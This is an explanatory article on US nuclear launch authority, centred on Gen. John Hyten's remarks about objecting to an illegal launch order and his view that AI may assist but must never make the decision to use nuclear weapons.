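# Gen. John Hyten on human judgment, legality and the nuclear launch decision

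## Hyten's role and how a US nuclear launch order is given

John E. Hyten is a retired US Air Force general who commanded the country's nuclear forces from 2016 to 2019. In Halifax in November 2017, he said that if a president gave him an illegal order to launch nuclear weapons, he would tell the president it was illegal. In several later talks, he said that artificial intelligence can help with the nuclear mission but must never make the decision. Both remarks concern how a US president orders a nuclear strike and Hyten's role in that process.

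Hyten's background was in engineering and space operations. According to his official Department of Defense biography, *Retired General John E. Hyten*, he joined the Air Force in 1981 with a Harvard engineering degree, ran a software branch in a space defense office in the later 1980s, and led Air Force Space Command from August 2014 to October 2016. In November 2016 he took over United States Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces, and led it for three years. He then became vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the armed forces, and retired on 19 November 2021. He also served on the 2023 US Strategic Posture Commission, according to *General John Hyten*, a profile by the British defense institute RUSI.

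Of these posts, STRATCOM commander is the one with an operational role in a launch order. Even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs only advises. Gen. Mark Milley, then chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Sole authority

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and no one else has to agree. The Congressional Research Service derives this "sole authority" from the president's constitutional role as Commander in Chief, and says neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

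The rule that only the president can order a nuclear strike did not exist when the United States bombed Hiroshima. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, shows that the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the bombing directive of July 1945, under which the air forces were to drop further bombs as they became ready. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, the head of the bomb project reported that a third weapon would be ready in about a week. Marshall replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Harry Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

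The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put atomic weapons in the custody of a civilian commission and let the president direct their delivery to the armed forces. That November, Truman announced that, by law, only the president could authorize the use of the bomb, but as Knight-Boyle points out, the Act did not require his approval for each use. In July 1948 Truman told his defense secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use the bomb. The National Security Council made the rule explicit on 16 September, when it adopted the conclusions of a paper called NSC-30, which left the decision to the Chief Executive "when he considers such decision to be required".

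The president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch began as a restraint on generals. The usual argument for it today is that one person can answer an incoming attack within minutes and a committee probably can't. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, has described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision. Presidents have applied the rule with varying strictness, and some delegated launch authority in advance to military commanders. The principle has survived every review, most recently in the Pentagon's 2024 report to Congress on nuclear employment.

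### The NC3 system

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, procedures and people that warn of attack and carry a launch order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Department of Defense's handbook chapter, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, lists five functions for them: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing them.

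The main command post is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. STRATCOM has its own operations center at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. If an attack destroyed both, aircraft would take over. One is the E-4B, a modified Boeing 747 kept ready to take off within minutes. Another is the E-6B, whose crew can relay orders to submarines and bombers, and can launch land-based missiles if the ground crews cannot.

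Machines have done part of this work for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) traces the present missile-warning satellites back to a generation from the 1970s. Their infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket engine and send the data directly to ground stations for processing, and warning staff read the results on automated displays. So Hyten was objecting to machines making the decision, not to all automation in NC3. He was also responsible for the system, because Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made STRATCOM the single operational commander for NC3 in 2018.

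### From warning to launch

Much of the work behind a nuclear launch order happens long before any crisis. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions, and military planners then choose targets, match weapons to them and draft a set of strike options. The secretary and the chairman take part in approving these options, and lawyers are present throughout the process. A military aide carries the approved options in a briefcase known as the "football", which is kept near the president at all times.

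The lawyers apply the law of armed conflict, the international rules on the use of force in war. Under military necessity, an attack must serve a legitimate military purpose. Distinction requires commanders to direct attacks at military objectives and not at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military objective. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2020) write in their nuclear doctrine that this law governs nuclear and conventional weapons alike, and the 2024 report, as the Arms Control Association noted, repeated that all nuclear plans must be consistent with it. Legal review predates Hyten; in *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict*, Hayes (2026) describes released documents in which STRATCOM's lawyers advised commanders and targeting staff from the late 1990s on. The rules may permit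 more than a lay reader expects. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, argued that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians would be proportionate if it saved 170 million American ones, provided the planner could demonstrate to the lawyer that it would.

If an adversary launched missiles, the satellites would detect them almost at once. Ground stations would send the data to STRATCOM, the Pentagon command center and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attack on North America. Radars could pick up long-range missiles roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where they came from. The Department of Defense wants two independent sources using different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, and staff also confirm the displays by voice with the sensor sites. NORAD's commander then judges whether an attack on North America is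 under way. This judgment is factual advice to the president and carries no authority to respond. Weaver says there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty" in early warning, and a president in a hurry might decide before the radars had reported.

Meanwhile, officers would be gathering people on a secure call. Gen. Robert Kehler, who ran STRATCOM before Hyten, says that increasingly senior people would join until someone brought in the president. In a massive surprise attack, the president would probably join immediately. Once the discussion turned to nuclear options, the call would become a formal decision conference run by the duty officer in charge of the Pentagon command center. Insiders disagree about how the president would first be notified. Some have said it could be an ordinary call to the president's cell phone, while Kehler and Weaver both describe a formal procedure.

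The STRATCOM commander's part begins here, and Hyten described it himself at Harvard on 14 November 2018. In the transcript, U.S. Strategic Command's *John F. Kennedy, Jr. Forum* (2018), he says that the president would want to talk to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the secretaries of state and defense, and him. A staff of experts would advise Hyten. He would walk the president through a "very, very complicated set of options", in plain English and over a telephone or radio, and recommend one. But "only he can decide what to do", Hyten said of the president. He had said much the same to senators before he took the job. Most military commanders pass the execution of operations down to subordinates, and he could not do that with the nuclear mission, so he had to be reachable at every moment. (The equipment for this had once filled a backpack. By 2018 it was a small phone, which he had with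 him on stage.)

The president could then pick a prepared option, ask STRATCOM to build another, wait, or do nothing. STRATCOM's planners can plan a new strike fairly quickly if it uses a few weapons, but not if it uses hundreds. Lawyers would also review the new plan, on a shorter timetable. The president need not ask for the advisers' views or follow them, and any of the advisers might be unreachable.

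A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts conclude that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Hyten thought the public misunderstood how much time there would be. He said that only a mass attack from Russia leaves just a few minutes, and that every other scenario leaves "lots of time". He recalled an exercise in which Ash Carter, then defense secretary, said at least ten times that the president did not have to decide yet and could call someone first.

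The two accounts are compatible. The ten-minute limit applies only to a president who wants to fire before incoming warheads land, although Cold War planners built the system for such an attack. Waiting would put the land-based missiles at risk, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call survivable only "if launched before an incoming adversary attack arrives", and could expose the command system to damage. Submarines at sea would remain. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that current policy lets a president "ride out" an attack and respond later, though the loss of life would be catastrophic.

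A president who decided to launch would next have to prove his identity to the command center, using a code on a plastic card, the "biscuit", which he or his aide carries. The code only confirms that the person speaking is the president, contrary to the popular idea that he holds "the nuclear codes". The check does not cover whether the order is wise or lawful.

Staff at the Pentagon command center would then turn the launch order into a short encrypted message containing the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. They could send it within about a minute. Public accounts differ on STRATCOM's role in this step. The Congressional Research Service says the president's order goes to both the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and STRATCOM implements it, while Knight-Boyle says the Pentagon center prepares the message for broadcast to the crews. The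 difference matters for whether a president could bypass STRATCOM's commander.

To carry out the order, the crews open safes, take out sealed cards and compare the codes. For land-based missiles, five two-person crews control each squadron of 50, and each crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys at the set time. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if six of the ten officers refused. They could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrived. A submarine needs about 15 minutes to launch, and reportedly four people have to take part. Commanders can recall bombers but not missiles that have been launched. The crews can tell that an order is genuine, but they have almost no information about why the president gave it.

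This outline is public, and official documents support most of it, but much of the working detail is not public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the president acts through "established emergency action procedures", which they keep in separate volumes. The president's planning guidance is secret, though Congress receives an unclassified description. Hyten would not say at Harvard what the exercise scenario was or how the players did. Knight-Boyle uses the word "reportedly" for some of the best-known details, including the look of the biscuit, the length of the message (about 150 characters) and the four people on the submarine. No president has ever given a real launch order through this process.

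The process can also begin with the president. Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, distinguishes between cases where the military wakes up the president and cases where the president wakes up the military. In the second case there may be no incoming attack, and so no warning to check and no deadline for deciding. The president would still have to reach a command center, prove his identity and have the staff there send the order. Kehler expects those staff would ask questions and call in senior advisers. At Harvard, Hyten described a "very collaborative process", but he was talking about what happens "if we're attacked". The law does not require a president who starts the conversation himself to consult anyone.

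## What Hyten said about an illegal launch order, and whether it could be refused

On 14 November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's authority to order a nuclear strike, the first congressional hearing on the subject since 1976. Donald Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" that August, and several senators wanted to know whether anybody could stop him from ordering an attack. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told them that the military must refuse an illegal order. Four days later a journalist asked Hyten, then the STRATCOM commander, about the same issue.

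### The exchange in Halifax

The journalist was Steve Clemons of *The Atlantic*, who was moderating the panel "Nukes: The Fire and the Fury" at the Halifax International Security Forum in Nova Scotia. According to the forum's transcript (2017), Clemons said Kehler had implied that a commander could push back, and asked whether Hyten had thought about having that conversation with the president. "I have and we talk about it," Hyten answered. A little irritated, he remarked that some people seemed to think the military was stupid.

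Hyten attributed his confidence to the training in the law of armed conflict that he had received in each of his 36 years of service. He listed the law's principles as necessity, distinction, proportionality and unnecessary suffering. For 20 years the standard example in training was the 1968 massacre of civilians by US soldiers in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder for it. The lesson was that "if you execute an unlawful order you will go to jail", perhaps for life. Hyten said this applied to nuclear weapons just as it did to small arms.

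Hyten said the process was "not that complicated." He would advise the president, and the president would tell him what to do, "and if it's illegal, guess what's going to happen?" Clemons suggested, "You say no." Hyten replied, "I'm going to say, Mr. President, it's illegal." The president would then ask what would be legal, and they would come up with "options of a mix of capabilities" for the situation.

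The news coverage used stronger verbs. Reuters' headline was *US Nuclear General Says Would Resist ‘Illegal’ Trump Strike Order*, and the Canadian National Observer's was *U.S. nuclear commander says he would resist 'illegal' order from Trump*. News 9 (2017) wrote that he would "push back", and Army Times that he would "refuse to execute" the order. The Los Angeles Times wrote that he would not obey it and that such an order "can be refused". Earlier that week, PBS had used the same words in its headline *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017), about Kehler, who had in fact said so.

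"Push back" fairly describes what Hyten said, while "refuse" is a reasonable inference, because an officer who expects to go to jail for carrying out an order presumably won't carry it out. But when Clemons suggested the word "no", Hyten answered with an objection and an alternative. He didn't tell the audience what he would do if the president repeated the order after hearing the objection.

Some of the coverage also reported that Hyten had discussed the scenario with Trump, but the transcript doesn't clearly support this. The "we" in "we talk about it" could mean Hyten and the president, or Hyten and his staff. An archive entry on the Halifax International Security Forum transcript, begun by the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein, interprets it as STRATCOM's leaders and raises the question of how often and how formally they discussed the problem. Coverage also included the claim that Hyten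 would be the last person Trump spoke to before a launch. In the full panel transcript, the Halifax International Security Forum's *Nukes* (2017), Clemons makes that claim, not Hyten.

### Objecting, refusing and stopping a launch

An officer who dislikes a launch order can do several things, and they have very different effects:

- Advising against the order means telling the president that it is unwise. If he insists, the order is still lawful and the officer must carry it out.
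- Objecting on legal grounds means telling the president that the order is illegal. He can then change it, ask for another legal opinion, or repeat it.
- Refusing means declining to do one's own part in carrying out the order.
- Vetoing means stopping the launch, because it cannot go ahead without the officer's consent.
- Bypassing is the president's move. He gets the order carried out without the officer, by replacing him or by going around him.

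At Halifax, Hyten described giving advice and objecting on legal grounds. Kehler had gone further at a hearing in Washington, published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). Senator Ben Cardin asked him whether he could disobey the commander in chief if a nuclear first strike failed the legal test of proportionality. Kehler said yes, though he conceded that it would be "a very difficult conversation".

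When Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen next, Kehler said he would have told the president, "I have a question about this," and that he was not ready to proceed. Johnson asked, "And then what happens?" People laughed, and Kehler admitted, "I do not know exactly."

Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense, said that if the commander refused, the president would probably tell the defense secretary to order the commander to launch. If that didn't work, the president could replace the secretary or the commander. McKeon thought this would be a constitutional crisis. No officer could veto the launch, though, because the president has sole authority to order it.

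### The duty to disobey

The duty to refuse illegal orders, which Hyten and Kehler invoked, has a firm legal basis but a narrow scope. Colangelo (2018), in *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders*, traces it to the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, whose charter rejected the defense of following orders. If obeying an illegal order can be a crime, the officer has to refuse. Sagan and Weiner (2021), a political scientist and a lawyer at Stanford, point out that officers who carry out an unlawful nuclear attack, including the STRATCOM commander, might personally face prosecution under the War Crimes Act of 1996. They quote Hyten's remark about jail as the best illustration of how the threat of prosecution gives senior officers a reason to insist on the law.

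The duty to refuse applies to a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that a person of ordinary sense would know is illegal. As Colangelo explains, military command would break down if subordinates second-guessed every order of debatable legality. The Pentagon's manual gives the example of an order to fire on shipwrecked people. An Iraq veteran's opinion article in the Deccan Herald, *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation*, contrasts shooting a prisoner, which is clearly illegal, with bombing a house that may contain insurgents, whose legality is less clear. An officer who wrongly refuses a lawful order also commits an offense, but Hyten mentioned only the danger of obeying an illegal one.

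This test is hard to apply to nuclear orders. Colangelo argues that if conventional weapons could achieve the same or a similar military aim near civilians, a nuclear strike there would most likely be manifestly illegal. But someone has to make that comparison for a specific target at a specific time, and Colangelo also accepts that an order is not manifestly illegal if its illegality depends solely on situational judgment. A STRATCOM commander is better placed than an ordinary soldier, because he has planners and lawyers to advise him and could actually know that an order was illegal. Even so, he might have to decide a question on which competent lawyers disagree. By contrast, *Manifestly Unlawful* (2023), a law journal article, concludes that no Russian nuclear strike on Ukrainian targets could be lawful, and advises Russian commanders to refuse any such order.

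### Testing Hyten's argument

Hyten's reassurance at Halifax depends on four premises: officers must not obey illegal orders, the president would consult him, he could tell the order was illegal, and the president would then ask for a legal option. How plausible these premises are depends on the kind of order.

#### A sudden strike on a city

Hyten's argument is strongest when no attack is under way and the president orders a nuclear strike on a foreign city to kill its people. Sagan and Weiner conclude that the law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, even as a reprisal for an attack on American civilians. The US government has in the past disputed the point about reprisals, but a president with no attack to answer couldn't use that argument. A STRATCOM commander would recognize the order as illegal and would have to refuse it.

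A president might instead name a military headquarters in the same city as the target. The commander would then have to judge whether the expected civilian deaths were excessive, which might not be obvious. Sagan and Weiner say the attack would still be unlawful if its real purpose was to cause the "incidental" deaths, but the president need not reveal his purpose. At the hearing, Senator Todd Young asked what standard an officer should use to decide whether a strike was necessary and proportionate. McKeon knew of no strict standard, and Kehler could not describe one "off the top of my head". Their answers are hard to reconcile with Hyten's comment that applying the law is "not that difficult".

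The judgment also depends on lawyers who feel free to object. Moore writes in *The Duty to Disobey Unlawful Orders* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in February 2025. Rosa Brooks, a law professor at Georgetown, said this was what you do when you plan to break the law. STRATCOM has its own legal advisers, so the dismissals did not end the review of nuclear orders, but they may have made it riskier for a military lawyer to tell a commander no.

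Another possible ground for refusal, which Hyten did not raise, is the lack of authorization from Congress. McKeon argued that starting a war with a nuclear-armed country requires this authorization, so a first strike without it would be illegal whatever the target. When Senator Chris Murphy asked whether officers would consider this kind of authority in judging an order, Kehler said, "Sure." But Peter Feaver, the third witness, warned that the president's lawyers might find authority elsewhere. The Korean War, for instance, ended in an armistice, and old UN resolutions might still provide a legal basis for a strike on North Korea.

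In this scenario, the president would probably consult Hyten. Feaver told the senators that a president who simply said "I am angry, and I want something done" would need many people's cooperation, and their questions would slow him down. It is harder to be confident that he would then ask for a legal option. That depends on how one person would behave, and the senators had called the hearing because some of them did not trust his temperament. If he insisted, a refusal would at least delay him while he found a new commander, which would be useful with no missiles on the way.

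#### A reviewed option, ordered on warning of attack

The president might pick an option from the football after satellites and radars report incoming missiles. Kehler said that at this point "we were into a playbook", which lawyers had already vetted. The president would therefore already have chosen a legal option and would not need to ask for one. The commander would probably be on the call, but he would have little reason to think the order illegal and only minutes to reconsider. Feaver believed that in such a case the system would carry out whatever the president ordered.

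Lawyers review launch options in advance on certain assumptions, and the actual crisis may not match them. In a written answer after the hearing, Kehler said that more legal discussion would be appropriate if the real scenario was "completely different" from those considered in planning. He could also imagine saying "Wait. Stop." even when time was short. But a legal review done months earlier cannot establish that a warning is real. If the warning were false, everyone involved could sincerely believe the president's order was lawful, and no one would raise Hyten's objection.

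#### An order that does not go through the commander

Hyten's argument fails if the president doesn't consult him. He can't object to an order he hasn't heard about, and the president can't ask him for an alternative.

Leaving him out would not by itself make the order illegal. Johnson asked Kehler whether an order that had skipped the usual process would be unlawful. Kehler said no, but that the commander would still have to determine whether it was legal. The law on the chain of command, which McKeon quoted in his written answers, offers little protection either. It sends orders from the president to the defense secretary and then to the responsible commander, but the provision begins "Unless otherwise directed by the President".

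Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a prominent critic of the launch system, objected to Kehler's testimony at the time, saying that a president could send his order straight to the Pentagon command center, which would pass it to the crews. If so, the STRATCOM commander is an important adviser, but the order doesn't have to go through him. Public accounts differ on STRATCOM's role in sending the order, so they don't settle whether Blair was right. In McKeon's scenario, the president could also overcome a commander's refusal, though more slowly, by replacing him.

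Other people would still have to carry out the order, but missile crews would have difficulty judging whether it was legal. Kehler, who had spent much of his early career in missile launch centers, said he "had no way to know" whether his target was legal and relied on his superiors to check. McKeon said the system is meant to leave that decision to the four-star generals and the secretary rather than a 23-year-old lieutenant. If the president has bypassed those generals, nobody has made the legal check that the lieutenant relies on.

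Maj. Harold Hering lost his career over a version of this problem. In late 1973, during Richard Nixon's presidency, Hering was training as a missile officer in California after flying rescue helicopters in Vietnam. He asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and moved to discharge him. It argued at the board of inquiry that an officer who turns the key does not need to know whether the order is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975. He always said that he would have obeyed a launch order and had only wanted to know what checks existed above him.

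### Civilian control and deterrence

Some people thought it was dangerous even to talk about refusing nuclear orders. In July 2017 someone asked Adm. Scott Swift, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, whether he would launch a nuclear attack on China if Trump ordered it. Colangelo (2017), in *Would the Military Really Have to Obey a Trump Command*, reports that Swift promptly said yes and explained that everyone in the military swears to obey the president as commander in chief. Swift did not necessarily disagree with Hyten, since nobody had asked Swift about an illegal attack, but he emphasized the duty to obey an elected president, while Hyten emphasized the limits of that duty.

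At the Senate hearing, Marco Rubio accepted that soldiers must refuse to massacre a village, but he feared "bunker lawyers" who would disobey any order they disagreed with, even though voters had chosen the president partly to make this decision. He also worried that allies would doubt American protection and build their own weapons, and that North Korea might think it could get away with an attack. Senator James Risch told Pyongyang directly that the president would decide, quickly if necessary, and that lawyers would not be arguing about proportionality in the heat of battle. Kehler warned that conflicting signals could cause "confusion, or paralysis" among the forces. He, Feaver and McKeon all pointed to existing safeguards, and the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority* reported that they urged Congress to be careful about changing the procedures.

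Deterrence mainly requires that the United States can respond to an attack, and lawyers have already approved options for doing so. An officer's readiness to refuse an unprovoked strike on a city would not affect those options, though it could weaken threats to use nuclear weapons first, which Rubio, Kehler and Feaver all thought it useful to keep ambiguous. The concern about civilian control is more serious than the one about deterrence. Refusing a manifestly unlawful order does not challenge an elected president, because he has no authority to give one. But an officer who refuses an order of debatable legality substitutes his own judgment for the president's, and the legality of many nuclear orders would be debatable.

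Senator Ed Markey thought relying on officers gave too little protection. He said the president had hired most of the people who were supposed to resist him, and added, "I don't think that we should be trusting the generals to be a check". He had introduced a bill requiring Congress to authorize any nuclear first strike.

These concerns came up again after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Two days later Gen. Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reviewed the launch procedures with the senior officers of the Pentagon command center. In September 2021 the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported that he had told the officers to involve him if anyone gave a launch order. Critics accused him of inserting himself into the chain of command. Milley told Congress that he had only made sure everyone knew the procedure, and that the president alone could order a launch.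 On either account, he did not assume that consultation would happen without a reminder.

Hyten, Milley's deputy, spoke in public twice that week. The day before the story broke, a congressional staffer asked him about the perception that the military was no longer apolitical. According to the Brookings Institution's transcript, *A Conversation with Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2021), he called civilian control "one of the greatest strengths of our country" and promised to stay out of politics after he retired. He didn't mention Milley's meeting. He spoke again on 17 September, when the story was widely known. Mezey's (2021) summary of that event, *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff discusses the future*, records no comment on Milley either, though it may leave things out.

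### The 2025 video on illegal orders

In November 2025 the duty to disobey illegal orders became the subject of a criminal investigation. Six Democratic members of Congress, including Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, released a video telling members of the military and the intelligence agencies that they could and must refuse illegal orders. Trump called this "seditious behavior, punishable by death". Hegseth ordered a review of Kelly's conduct, and in January 2026 he censured Kelly and began proceedings to reduce his retired rank and pension. He accused Kelly of counseling troops to refuse lawful orders.

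Both attempts at punishment soon met legal setbacks. Kelly sued on 12 January. In February a grand jury declined to indict any of the six, and prosecutors reportedly persuaded none of the jurors. Two days later Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the Pentagon's action against Kelly, writing that the defendants had "trampled on" Kelly's freedom of speech. The injunction protects a retired officer's speech about illegal orders, but it doesn't settle which orders are illegal or what happens to a serving officer who refuses one.

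The lawmakers did not mention Hyten or nuclear weapons in the video, but they were repeating the long-standing rule he had learned in his annual training. Published accounts of the lawsuit do not show either side relying on his remark. Haley Fuller, writing for Military.com, criticized the lawmakers for not naming a specific order or giving examples of what troops should refuse. Hyten had been almost as general in Halifax. Although he had been talking about Trump, Trump nominated him for vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 2019.

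## Why Hyten said a machine must never decide on nuclear use

When Hyten talked about illegal orders, he assumed that one person would give the order and another could object to it. Between 2017 and 2020 he also spoke publicly at least four times about artificial intelligence (AI) in war. He wanted the military to use AI widely but leave the decision to fight to people.

### Four statements, 2017 to 2020

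The earliest occasion was in Canada in 2017, as Hyten recalled in a talk at Harvard in November 2018, according to U.S. Strategic Command's transcript. He was speaking with Eric Schmidt, then head of Google's parent company, about AI in the future of defense. The moderator asked both men whether a human would always make the decision to respond to an attack.

Hyten didn't name the event, but it was almost certainly the Halifax forum, where he also made the remark about illegal orders. Control Risks' *Over nukes and lobster a world takes shape*, an attendee's account, places Hyten and Schmidt there in November 2017. National Observer's *Tap young talent on looming security issues, Google executive urges* reports that Schmidt spoke on the Saturday about AI and technology that doesn't need human control. Schmidt wasn't on Hyten's nuclear panel, so they must have shared another session. Neither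 report quotes Hyten on AI.

His next statement came in April 2018, in an interview for Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM’s Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3*. He had just sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the requirements for a new NC3 system, and the interviewer asked how AI would affect it. "I think AI can play an important part," Hyten said, but he added that anything nuclear needed people "at critical points". "There can be no mistakes and somebody has to check," he said, so there had to be "humans in the loop".

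Some later writing quotes only the favorable half of this answer. In *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*, Rautenbach (2022) quotes the phrase "important part" as a sign that the United States might put AI into NC3, but leaves out the limit Hyten set in the same answer. The shortened quotation still supports Rautenbach's point, because Hyten did expect AI in NC3. Rautenbach's footnote for the quotation cites Reiner and Wehsener (2019), *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*.

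Hyten gave his fullest answer at Harvard on 14 November 2018, when a student worried about AI and hypersonic missiles asked whether the government would ever adopt an autonomous response to an attack. Hyten said that AI could help in the nuclear mission, but "What it can never do is pull the trigger." He said that a human had to do that, based on everything he or she "sees, feels, understands", and that a machine never could, "even with full AI capabilities". He said the responsibility was solely the president's.

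In September 2020, as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Hyten applied the same rule to all wars. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Ethics Play Important Part in AI Development, Vice Chairman Says* (2020) paraphrases him as telling a Pentagon symposium on AI that the nation's leaders, not AI, should always decide whether to enter an armed conflict. If they chose to fight, he added, the military should make full use of AI under human control.

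Hyten's wording at Harvard was inconsistent. He said that AI could never "pull the trigger", then that it could never "be involved with the fundamental decision" to start a war, and finally that it shouldn't be "the first to pull the trigger". Taken literally, the second statement would rule out much of the help he wanted from AI, and the third would not cover retaliation, which the student had asked about. He probably meant that a person must make the choice to use nuclear weapons.

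### Error and responsibility

Hyten had two separate arguments. In the Breaking Defense interview, he argued that somebody had to check the machine because it might be wrong. At Harvard, he argued that the choice was a human being's responsibility, however good the machine was.

The argument from error depends on how often machines are wrong. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security made a strong version of it in a January 2025 debate that appears in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025). Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off otherwise. Scharre said an AI system that is right 80 or 90 percent of the time might be fine in many fields, but not for nuclear weapons.

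However, people also make mistakes. Rautenbach notes that automation could reduce near misses caused by fatigue, bias and human error. If machines became more reliable than the officers checking them, those officers would have less reason to overrule them. The check would still be useful when an officer knew something the machine did not. Scharre gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a warning of five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov thought a surprise attack would involve far more than five, and he knew that the satellite warning system was new, so he correctly reported a malfunction. But a better system could take both of those facts into account, so his case also supports improving the software.

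The argument from responsibility doesn't weaken as AI improves. Hyten didn't develop it at length, so the reasoning here is a reconstruction. Voters choose a president partly to make this decision, and they can hold him to account for it. An officer who carries out an illegal order can go to jail. A machine can't be held to account or jailed. Its designers might share the blame for a bad launch, but they would not have chosen to fight that war.

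It is less clear what Hyten meant by "feels". If he meant that people with feelings make better decisions about mass killing, there is evidence against him. *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes "psychic numbing", in which people's concern does not keep pace with the number of victims and sometimes falls as the number rises. He may instead have meant that whoever orders mass killing should at least be able to grasp what it is. Scharre similarly said that an AI would never "feel sick to its stomach" about getting it wrong.

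Hyten's position has a drawback that he did not discuss. If a machine would start fewer mistaken wars than presidents would, reserving the decision for presidents means accepting some extra risk of a mistaken war. Holding a president responsible also can't replace checking whether a warning is real, because a president can be fully responsible for a launch and still have acted on a false warning.

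### In the loop and on the loop

Hyten asked for humans in the loop, which means a system can't take a given step until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The difference is greatest when that person is confused, distracted or cut off, because the first system then does nothing while the second goes ahead.

Gen. Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then the commander of NORAD, wanted to rely less on the human in the loop that Hyten had asked for. According to FedScoop's *AI needs humans ‘on the loop’ not ‘in the loop’*, he told a Senate hearing that the military had to "get away from" the human in the loop, and that sometimes "the human is the loop". His main reason was hypersonic missiles, which can fly at 15 times the speed of sound and maneuver to avoid older sensors. He thought waiting for human approval at each step would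 take too long. He also said AI was still far from ready to alert the military to incoming threats.

O'Shaughnessy was talking about detecting and defending against attacks, and he did not propose launching nuclear weapons this way. Still, his approach conflicts with Hyten's on warning. Hyten told Breaking Defense that when a missile alert reached him, his first thought was "is it valid?", and that this was why there were humans at the radars and in the operations centers. If software judged that an attack was under way while officers merely watched, the president would still decide whether to launch, but would be relying on a warning that no human had checked.

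Speakers sometimes blur the two terms. Sarah Mineiro, who argued for more AI in NC3 in the debate with Scharre, made an exception for automated release of nuclear weapons "with humans not on the loop". Taken literally, her exception would allow a system to launch by itself if a person was watching. She probably didn't mean that, but Hyten's rule forbids it.

### Assisting and deciding

The hard cases for AI in the nuclear forces are the systems that advise the president. Many other uses are far removed from a launch decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) gives the example of predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and even Scharre thought it sensible to design computer chips with AI.

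Suppose satellites detect what looks like an attack, and the president has eight minutes to choose a response. An AI system rates the warning as genuine. It then ranks three options: striking the attacker's remaining missile bases, launching a larger strike that also hits command centers, and waiting to see whether warheads land. The president picks the top-ranked option.

A human has pulled the trigger, so this arrangement meets the condition Hyten set at Harvard. But it may not meet his demand in the Breaking Defense interview that somebody check the evidence. The president can't tell from the White House whether a satellite is working, so he depends on people further down the chain of command having looked at the evidence for themselves.

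Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the satellite system mistakes one harmless launch in 10,000 for an attack, and one launch in a million really is an attack. A million launches would then produce about 100 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm would have about a 1 percent chance of being genuine. If a radar crew made the same mistake just as rarely, but independently of the satellites, the two would agree on a false alarm only about once in 100 million launches, and an alarm that both confirmed would be about 99 percent likely to be genuine. If the crew instead trusted the satellite system's rating, the chance would stay at 1 percent.

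Ranking the responses is harder to test than rating the warning. Missile launches are common, so engineers can compare a warning system's ratings with what happened. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other systems could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. But no record of nuclear crises shows which response worked best. Scharre argued in 2025 that AI fails badly in situations unlike its training data. AI has since become much better at unfamiliar problems, which weakens his argument, but there is still no way to find out beforehand whether a ranking is good.

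Human advisers such as Hyten also recommend options, and they have no real nuclear war to learn from either. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* compares a set of AI models, each studying a different aspect of a crisis, to an "amplified version" of how national security staffs already work. So a machine's recommendation is still a recommendation, not a decision. But the president could ask Hyten what he was unsure about, and could hear the chairman or the secretary of state disagree with him. A machine's single ranked list shows no such disagreement unless someone designs it to.

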